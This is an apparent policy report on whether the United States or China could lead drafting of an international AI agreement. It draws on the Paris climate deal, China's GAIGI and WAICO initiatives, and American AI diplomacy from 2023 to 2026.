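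China kept bargaining after signing up to these texts. Rajamani records that the Like Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that included China, argued for separate reporting systems for rich and poor countries until the end of the Paris conference. Stern recalls that he was still in difficult negotiations with Chinese officials two days before the conference closed.

### Why each state set its own target

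At Copenhagen the United States would not accept binding targets unless China did, and China would not. The 2013 UN conference in Warsaw got around this by inviting every country to prepare a "nationally determined" contribution, letting each government decide what to promise. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires a government to submit such a plan, renew it every five years and pursue measures at home to carry it out, but does not require it to hit its target. The European Union and small island states had wanted targets to be binding, but the United States, China and India, among others, opposed this.

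The American objection had a lot to do with the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Obama's negotiators wanted an agreement that the president could accept without a Senate vote, which they thought was possible only if existing American law was enough to carry it out. No American law set a national emissions target. In the final hours at Paris, the French presidency presented a take-it-or-leave-it text in which developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The Americans could not accept "shall", and the Like Minded Developing Countries threatened to reopen other compromises if anyone changed it. After much discussion, the UN secretariat declared the word a typographical error and replaced it with "should".

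On September 3, 2016, the United States and China jointly submitted their documents for joining the Paris Agreement to UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016). To take effect, the agreement needed 55 parties that produced 55 percent of the world's emissions, and these two produced about 38 percent by the UN's count. It entered into force on November 4, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. Negotiators had not expected it to take effect before 2020, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Paris Agreement at Three Years Old*. The early start also meant that the United States could not leave until Trump's first term was nearly over, because a member cannot give notice of withdrawal for three years and must then wait another year.

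### American exits and Chinese conduct

The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined it once. 21st Century Chronicle gives the effective dates of the first exit and the return. The later dates come from two United Nations notices, both titled *United States of America* (2025 and 2026).

| American step | Formal notice | In effect | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Paris Agreement | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 | Stayed in; pledged carbon neutrality before 2060 |
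| Rejoins | January 20, 2021 | February 19, 2021 | Stayed in; resumed joint statements with Washington |
| Leaves Paris Agreement again | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 | Stayed in; announced a target for 2035 |
| Leaves UNFCCC | February 27, 2026 | February 27, 2027 | Stayed in |

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the UNFCCC. This is in some ways the most serious of these steps, because the Senate had approved the convention in 1992 with almost no opposition. That approval did not prevent the order, although critics could say that the Paris Agreement was easy to abandon because Obama's negotiators had avoided the Senate. No other country has announced that it wants to leave the UNFCCC, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

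China appears to have kept most of its promises. In *U.S.-China Climate Action After Paris Agreement*, a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations interview from Trump's first term, Kelly Sims Gallagher said that China had "faithfully implemented" its 2014 and 2015 pledges so far. Gallagher had advised the Obama administration on China and climate, so her assessment is not neutral. One example was a national carbon market, which China formally launched in 2017, though trading began only in 2021. The main 2014 pledge also let emissions rise until about 2030, so keeping it in those years did not require much.

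China's record also has weaker spots. In September 2016 both governments said they expected to be early participants in a UN scheme to offset airline emissions, but China stayed out of the pilot phase that started in 2021. A joint statement in 2023 covered methane, but Stern later said in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)* that China had not done enough about the gas.

### How much the bilateral step contributed

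Stern told the same magazine that the 2014 announcement was "the single most important event" in pushing the Paris Agreement forward. He said other governments saw the two old adversaries standing together and began to believe that a deal was possible. More than 180 countries had submitted plans by the time the Paris conference opened. The two governments claimed similar credit in 2016, though all these accounts come from parties praising their own work.

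The dates give some support to the opposite view, that the wider negotiation was already heading towards the Paris Agreement. Governments had agreed in 2011 to finish a new agreement by 2015, and at Warsaw, a year before Obama and Xi announced their contributions, they had agreed that each country would set its own. The European Union pledged a cut of at least 40 percent by 2030 in October 2014, as China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) notes. Other states also won provisions at Paris that were not in the two presidents' joint texts. Small island states got a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C. An informal group that included South Africa, Switzerland, New Zealand and the United States worked for stronger rules on accounting and reporting.

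The bilateral talks' contribution was probably narrower than Stern suggests. They produced a formula for settling the dispute that had blocked earlier talks, and negotiators at Lima and Paris used it almost word for word. They also brought the Paris Agreement into force years early, but they did not produce its design.

Critics can fairly call the terms weak, since no country has to meet its target. The bilateral step is harder to blame for this, because the United States and China had both refused binding targets at Copenhagen, five years before their announcement, and India refused them at Paris too. But poorer countries lost something. Rajamani points out that when every state sets its own target, there is little room to ask more of those that have done the most environmental harm. That outcome suited both the United States and China, which are two of the largest emitters in history.

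### Where AI differs

The climate agreements did not require either country to hold back a technology on which it thought its military strength depended. In 2014 Obama and Xi expanded joint research on carbon capture, efficient buildings and clean vehicles, and promised more trade in clean energy equipment. Kigali does restrict HFCs, but these are coolants, and the companies that used them wanted the treaty. An agreement to limit frontier models would restrict what both governments regard as a source of power, and Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly for military reasons.

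Breaking an AI agreement could harm the other side more than breaking a climate agreement. If China missed its emissions target, the United States would share slightly more warming with everyone else, and China would gain no weapon. If either country secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit, the other might face a military disadvantage that it could not easily reverse. Self-set targets without penalties would give neither side much reassurance against this. China could also stay in the Paris Agreement after the United States left with little risk to its own security, and it had a commercial reason to stay because it sells much of the world's clean energy equipment. It would have far less reason to keep limiting its own AI models while American companies trained theirs without limits.

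## What China has proposed and built

China has been publishing its own proposals on AI since 2023, and in July 2026 it turned one of them into the treaty that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). These texts are the best guide to what a Chinese draft of a wider agreement would contain.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 white paper

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) in Beijing on October 18, 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. The initiative is a short, non-binding list of principles. It calls on states to respect each other's sovereignty when they sell AI abroad, and not to use AI to spread disinformation or meddle in other countries' affairs. It also says that every country should have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and that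 major powers should be careful with military uses. China also used it to object to exclusive blocs and to states that use a technological monopoly to disrupt supply chains, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China.

On safety, China proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It also called on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to make sure that AI always stays under human control. GAIGI does not ban any kind of model, set a threshold above which testing becomes compulsory, or cover inspections or nuclear weapons.

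The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", creates a problem for any later treaty. In a text submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) proposed that states give equal weight to development and *anquan*. Paul Triolo, a researcher who wrote about the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that Chinese officials have used the word more often for public safety and social stability than for dangerous models (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Two delegations could therefore agree on a safety article while understanding its obligations differently.

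China made two further proposals at the same annual conference on July 26, 2025. One was a 13-point action plan, which Xinhua published in full as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", and most of its points are about spreading the technology. China wants governments to build digital infrastructure, improve the supply of data, use AI in industry and public services, and help poorer countries acquire it. Under the one point that deals mainly with safety, governments would assess risks, sort AI systems into tiers, build testing systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. China also asks for more research on making models interpretable.

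The action plan is more practical than GAIGI but hardly stricter, because a government could carry out all thirteen points and still let its companies train any model.

The other proposal was WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang announced at the conference. Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

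Xi himself proposed the organization on November 1, 2025, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally done so at a multilateral summit. Xi hoped that members would cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He asked all countries to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair" but did not ask them to accept a limit on their models.

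On June 17, 2026, China published a white paper on global governance in general. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said at the launch that preparations for WAICO were speeding up and that everyone was welcome. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the official reason for the new body was a call from the "Global South", meaning developing countries, to close the digital divide. The AI news from the launch was about access and cooperation rather than dangerous capabilities.

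### The WAICO agreement

Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote international cooperation and governance on AI and to keep AI development orderly, "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi had used the quoted words in Gyeongju.

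A search found no published text of the agreement, although one may exist. The legislature's decision to ratify it, printed in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence and does not include the agreement. The Foreign Ministry's summary does not cover WAICO's organs, voting rules or funding, how members can amend the agreement, or how many must ratify it before it enters into force. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Slovak think tank, also found that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would pay for it (CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026)).

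It is therefore uncertain whether WAICO can draft rules that bind its members. The available descriptions suggest a more modest role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software, none of which requires the power to bind governments.

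A Chinese research institute describes a more ambitious organization. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute thinks WAICO will coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models, run a fund for training and computing in developing countries, and organize joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. This is the institute's own account, and the Foreign Ministry's summary includes none of these functions. Even if the institute is right, coordinating how governments classify risks would not by itself forbid a risky model.

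Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to do so and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo still described the organization as under preparation.

Russia followed within two weeks. On November 18, Казаков (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian government had accepted the agreement, which has the same legal effect as ratifying it. The decree instructs the Russian Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the depositary, the role that Washington, London and Moscow shared in the treaties of the 1960s.

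### What China has in its favour

Since GAIGI in 2023, China has consistently called for human control, risk tiers, equal rights to the technology and a larger voice for developing countries. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of GAIGI, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Blablová thinks China may look more stable and predictable than the United States because American policy has changed so quickly.

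China has been able to hold its position for years partly because it has asked for little and has not had to give anything up. It has, however, changed its choice of forum. In GAIGI, it supported discussions within the UN about an international institution for AI. It then founded one, WAICO, in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the four researchers, points out that WAICO runs alongside the UN's own process. Chinese officials see no conflict, since WAICO follows the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing.

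WAICO is the second advantage. China took it from a proposal to a signed treaty, with a headquarters and a list of members, in less than a year. No Western democracy of any size has joined, but China chose a subject that is popular with governments. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Graylin, most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building up their own capacity first. On the acceptance test, a text about training engineers and sharing computing power therefore has a large initial advantage over one about what states must not build.

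China can also point to binding rules at home. Its 2023 measures on generative AI set requirements for services before and after release, mainly to control prohibited or politically sensitive content. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the same collection, notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid discouraging honest innovation. Strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 appeared under these rules, which supports the Chinese claim that regulation and development can go together. This is weaker evidence about limits on frontier models, because rules on what a chatbot may write do not restrict how powerful its underlying model can be.

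China's open-weight models give its diplomats something to offer. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to *South China Morning Post* figures cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The article argues that China's bid to make the rules would have little force without such models. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through software and infrastructure than through documents, since a ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model may find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt.

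Popular software may not win votes for a treaty, since a government can use Qwen because it is cheap and still reject a Chinese draft. China may also make fewer of its models available abroad. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Chatham House adds that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models at all. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He suggests that they had not heard about the plan, that officials disagree among themselves, or that the planned restriction is narrow. Loke thinks a blanket ban is unlikely. A ban would hurt China's record on consistency more than anything else it has done on AI, because openness is central to what it has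 promised other countries.

### Carrying a WAICO text into the UN

WAICO could help China draft an agreement even if WAICO itself never binds anyone. Arindrajit Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that China could use the organization to build a consensus among its members and then take it to the UN. Blablová similarly expects WAICO to matter less for directly shaping governance principles than for giving China "a standing constituency for its UN positions".

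Officials from WAICO's member states would meet regularly in Shanghai, attend Chinese training courses and agree on definitions and standards. When a related text came up in New York or Geneva, a few dozen delegations would already know the Chinese wording and be somewhat attached to it. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, gave a similar warning to CEIAS, saying that China does not need WAICO to replace other forums as long as members promote its approach in them.

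The method has worked for China on a small scale. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote, a few months after an American one. But the 38 members make up only about a fifth of the Assembly, so China would need the votes of many other developing countries for a majority. More importantly, an Assembly majority can only recommend rules for frontier models, not impose them on the United States. The Assembly's 1968 vote commending the Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the text.

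### Chinese views of frontier risk

In July 2026, Xi used his first keynote at the Shanghai conference to divide AI risks into those internal to AI systems and those external to them, and to call for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Loke sees an overlap between Xi's two categories and Western worries about misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and misuse.

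Graylin attended the same conference and gave a much less hopeful account. The Chinese laboratories he spoke to generally treated safety as regulatory compliance, which they already found burdensome, and few prioritized the risk of losing control of an advanced system. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin concludes that proposals about loss of control will probably make no progress with Chinese officials, and that joint work to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons has a better chance.

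The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different people. Triolo was impressed mainly by Chinese research institutes and Xi's speech, while Graylin reported on companies and regulators. Both relied partly on private conversations that nobody else can check. If both are right, China has researchers who could help write a serious text on frontier risk and a president whose words would support it. But the companies and regulators who would have to carry it out are not yet much interested.

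The institutes do substantial technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that tests language models on hundreds of benchmarks. A Beijing group led by Zeng Yi studies catastrophic and existential risks and has built a benchmark for frontier safety. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international standards for evaluating models.

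The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents this community abroad. It emerged around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, when foreign governments were asking which Chinese body they should treat as the counterpart of the British and American institutes that test frontier models. China offered a network of existing organizations instead of creating a new agency. The association's name pairs "safety" with "development", as GAIGI does.

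For a treaty, CnAISDA would be mainly useful for exchanging testing methods and working on technical annexes. There is no sign that it could make a company hand over an unreleased model. Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he considers perhaps the country's most capable tester, has a legal right to examine models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also builds models that compete with theirs. To keep a promise to test frontier models before release, China would therefore need to create a new authority or give an existing one new powers.

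### Sovereignty, the seat and the missing limits

The most serious weakness in China's case as lead drafter is that none of its proposals since 2023 would clearly stop a company anywhere from training or releasing a more powerful model. China has already written much of what an agreement to help poorer countries use AI would contain. It has also shown that it can gather signatures, but it has not shown that it wants to limit frontier models.

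The emphasis on sovereignty also worries critics. GAIGI's rule against interfering in other countries through AI would protect a small state from foreign propaganda, but it would also protect a government that censors its own citizens. Caster argues that China's model of digital governance puts state control of information above human rights law. The term "human control" is similarly ambiguous. Chatham House observes that in China it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These objections would matter most to European governments, though they would matter less in an agreement confined to bioweapons or nuclear command, where states need not agree on free speech.

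A Shanghai-based WAICO will probably depend on China for its building, many of its staff and much of its money. The location alone does not prove much, since the UN is based in New York and often votes against the United States. Voting rules matter more. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts in Beijing, China holds just over a quarter of the votes. The most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone. The bank's members published these rules, and many Western governments joined anyway. Nobody can judge WAICO's rules in the same way without a published text.

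Chinese officials answer that the existing system is the unfair one. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of preventing "new historical injustice in AI" and said AI should not be a solo performance by one country. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (经济日报, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, argues that the technology is advancing quickly while its governance stays fragmented, and that developing countries are badly underrepresented. After the ratification, Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. These are fair points about representation, but they leave open who will control WAICO.

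Chinese companies' safety practices are another problem for a Chinese draft that asked others to report tests and accidents. A laboratory that treats safety as a matter of satisfying its regulator has little reason to tell the public what its tests found. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing. Several of the people Graylin met blamed Washington, arguing that limits on chips leave laboratories with too little computing power to test properly. The limits probably have some effect, but testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

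### Suspicion of American motives

The complaint about chips is part of a wider distrust of the United States. Graylin's contacts argued that if Washington cared most about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, since a laboratory short of resources is more likely to cut corners on safety. The Zhongjiao institute sees American export controls and small rule-making groups such as the G7 as a way to consolidate technological dominance. Many in Beijing would therefore see a treaty limit on the computing power used in training as another chip control, especially if the United States drafted it.

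If China wrote the first draft, it would probably include something on access to technology, and Washington would probably read that as an attempt to get chips in exchange for vague promises about safety. The request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts was for the United States to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, which they called an easy gesture of good faith. GAIGI already objects to such measures in general terms.

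But drafters could start from some of what Graylin heard. Several Chinese contacts, without being asked, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA and perhaps linked to the UN. In a conference session on cooperation, speakers proposed that the two countries keep their own laws and share only definitions, test suites and a format for reporting incidents. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions. The Zhongjiao institute criticizes Washington but lists six areas where cooperation is still possible. The first is joint governance of extreme risks, such as models that could help make biological weapons.

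None of these ideas is official Chinese policy, though some are more concrete than anything in GAIGI or the action plan. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but did not believe that the United States would keep an agreement, and better drafting would not remove that doubt.

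## What the United States has proposed, signed and refused

Chinese doubts about American promises have some basis in recent history. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States wrote a declaration on military AI, signed a European treaty on AI and human rights, refused to sign a summit statement in Paris and voted against a UN panel of scientists. The change of president in January 2025 explains most of this reversal. But the Trump administration has since shifted too, agreeing in September 2026 to talk with China about some of the risks it had dismissed a year earlier.

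### What the Biden administration wrote and signed

The Biden administration's most successful drafting was on military AI. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the U.S. Department of State published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Under the declaration, armed forces would use AI in line with international humanitarian law and within "a responsible human chain of command and control". A revised version followed in November. Under it, states should rigorously test military AI systems, train their users and build in safeguards, according to AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. The revision dropped a sentence in the February version about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

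By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The endorsements are good evidence that Washington can write a text on AI and find support for it within about a year. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same with a treaty, because the declaration is not binding and mostly describes what the Pentagon already required of itself. China and Russia did not endorse it.

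The United States has signed the first binding international convention on AI, but others drafted it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the convention, and American officials took part as observers. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in Vilnius on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. The United States has not ratified it.

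Members of the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the systems' risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that affect them. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", a choice American negotiators had pushed for. The convention also exempts national security and leaves out defence altogether. So even an administration that worried about AI risk and liked treaties worked to keep binding international rules from applying to private developers.

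In November 2024 the Biden administration convened in San Francisco the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The founding members were nine countries and the European Union, with the United States as the first chair. China was not a member. A month later Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations lists as a "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council.

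### Paris and the Action Plan

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed a new order calling for an action plan, according to an encyclopedia article, *AI Action Plan*.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI and protecting workers. Vance also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy, *'Deregulatory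 flavor'*, Fox News, 2025). He said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (Dawn, 2025). He probably meant mainly China.

The United States then refused to sign the summit's joint statement. China and the European Union signed it, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. In the statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, governments promised to narrow digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals, but nothing in it limits what a company may build. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it wanted more practical detail on global governance, whereas Vance complained about too much regulation.

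The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", it names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, among others. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration complained that too many of these bodies' efforts had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and did not propose leaving them.

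Other parts of the plan are closer to what an international agreement might cover. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, would test whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA would share information about suspicious customers, and the United States would work with allies to get other countries to adopt such checks. For export controls, the administration wanted agreements among groups of allies, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". It could impose tariffs on allies that sold China items the United States refused to sell.

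### Two speeches in one week

On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), said at a Security Council debate on AI that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Critics of American policy quote this speech more often than any other.

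Kratsios was responding to real proposals. Earlier in the debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for global regulatory frameworks and a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Panama wanted an international framework for developing and deploying AI. The UN was also launching its Global Dialogue on AI Governance that week. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, responded to the American criticism by saying that the UN was not regulating AI. This was true of the dialogue, which is only a forum for discussion, but Guterres clearly hoped that states would go further.

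In the same speech, Kratsios listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* connects this to his rejection of global rules, since a government that doesn't believe in very large risks has little reason to want rules against them. Kratsios instead offered other countries American technology to build their own AI systems.

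The day before, however, Trump had announced in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025) that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a change of course, because the United States had rejected inspections under the convention in 2001. Trump planned to meet other leaders about the project, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025).

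The two speeches can be reconciled, because Trump wanted to use AI to check a treaty about something else, while Kratsios objected to international control over AI itself. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, included both ideas. It said that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements" and, two paragraphs later, that efforts to control AI through the UN are "counterproductive". A verification system for biological weapons would still need a great deal of international administration. Somebody would have to run it, decide what data it could access and tell a government that it was under suspicion.

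Russia called Trump's proposal "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, thought it could revive a debate that had hardly moved since 2001, though experts do not expect AI alone to solve the main problem, which is that vaccine and weapons laboratories use much the same equipment. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, was more sceptical. In the short run the sceptics were closer to right, as Fluegel found no further American action by December 2025.

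### New Delhi and the UN's scientists

Kratsios went further in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In the Security Council he had rejected control by international bodies, but in New Delhi he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and added that AI governance must be local (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also told governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this leaves governments very little to sign, because a declaration without obligations is symbolic and most treaties with obligations take away some self-determination.

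In the same speech, Kratsios welcomed "bilateral diplomacy" in the context of trade. He was describing the American AI Exports Program, through which the United States helps other countries buy American chips, models and data centers. He announced new financing for developing countries, help for their national AI companies and a corps of technical volunteers. This competes directly with China's offer of training and computing power. Neither offer includes limits on the recipient's or the seller's models.

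AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) notes that Kratsios spoke before the leaders issued their joint declaration. The United States and China then endorsed it. The declaration was voluntary and general, like the statement the United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, so the United States had no fixed rule against such texts. But that same month it voted in the General Assembly against appointing the members of a new scientific panel on AI. American diplomats thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, although it can only assess evidence and publish reports and cannot regulate anything.

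### Talks with China and a smaller G20

The US position became less clear in the second half of 2026. By August the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release, but a month later it had not published the text, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). Officials were also considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed the idea.

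The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. Before a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1 and 2, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organizations for AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that the official was opposing any body that could write rules, and did not say which rules Washington would like. Canada wanted more attention to safety and public trust. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to that system.

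The ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles, which Trump summarized as "INVEST, BUILD, COMMERCIALIZE, and DEPLOY Emerging Technologies", with smart rules and standards in place of more regulation. Townhall's *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (2026), an openly partisan article, reports that China, Russia and the European members all accepted them. If so, American officials won consensus on an AI text in a forum that includes China. They did so with principles that require very little of the G20's members, as China had done with its own proposals.

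Trump and Xi met at the White House later in September and agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the end of the month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a "Superintelligence Accord". *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the document as a one-page voluntary pledge.

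On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the fullest American case so far for talking to China about AI risk. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should guard against shared dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences. He proposed neither a treaty nor a limit on models.

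The G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December is the administration's next chance to put its view into an agreed text, but its aims there seem modest. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and that sources saw Miami mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The planned message on AI is the same as at Chapel Hill, that governments should not create new bodies to oversee AI.

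### What changed and what lasted

The two administrations differed most in how they treated the UN. The Biden administration used the Security Council to promote discussion of AI, and in March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Trump administration has used its speeches at the UN to argue against a UN role. The two administrations' language about risk differed just as sharply at first, but the gap has partly closed. In 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as a fixation, while in 2026 Bessent defended human control and testing before release, positions similar to those of Biden's officials.

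Much of US policy stayed the same from the Biden administration to the Trump administration. Both preferred voluntary texts, and neither wanted a binding international rule on private developers. Both kept a government office for testing frontier models, although Trump's officials took "safety" out of its name. The Biden administration left China out of its network of institutes, and the Trump administration named China as a problem in its Action Plan. Just Security observes that the Chinese plan of the same month avoids mentioning the United States or any other country. Both administrations also restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though the exact limits have changed several times.

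The lasting parts of the American position matter more to a drafter than the speeches. Another government could reasonably expect any American president of the next few years to support testing for cyber and biological risks, but it could not count on any of them to support a binding limit on what AI models American companies train.

### Global bodies and agreements between states

American officials and some outside analysts say the United States rejects global bodies but is open to agreements between states. The record since 2025 only partly supports this description. If they are right, a bilateral agreement would be the natural first step for Washington.

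| Date | What Washington said or did | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Refused the Paris statement | No: the text created no regulator |
| February 2025 | Vance warned against AI partnerships with authoritarian states | No |
| July 2025 | Action Plan preferred controls agreed among allies | Yes |
| September 2025 | Kratsios rejected "centralized control" at the UN | Yes |
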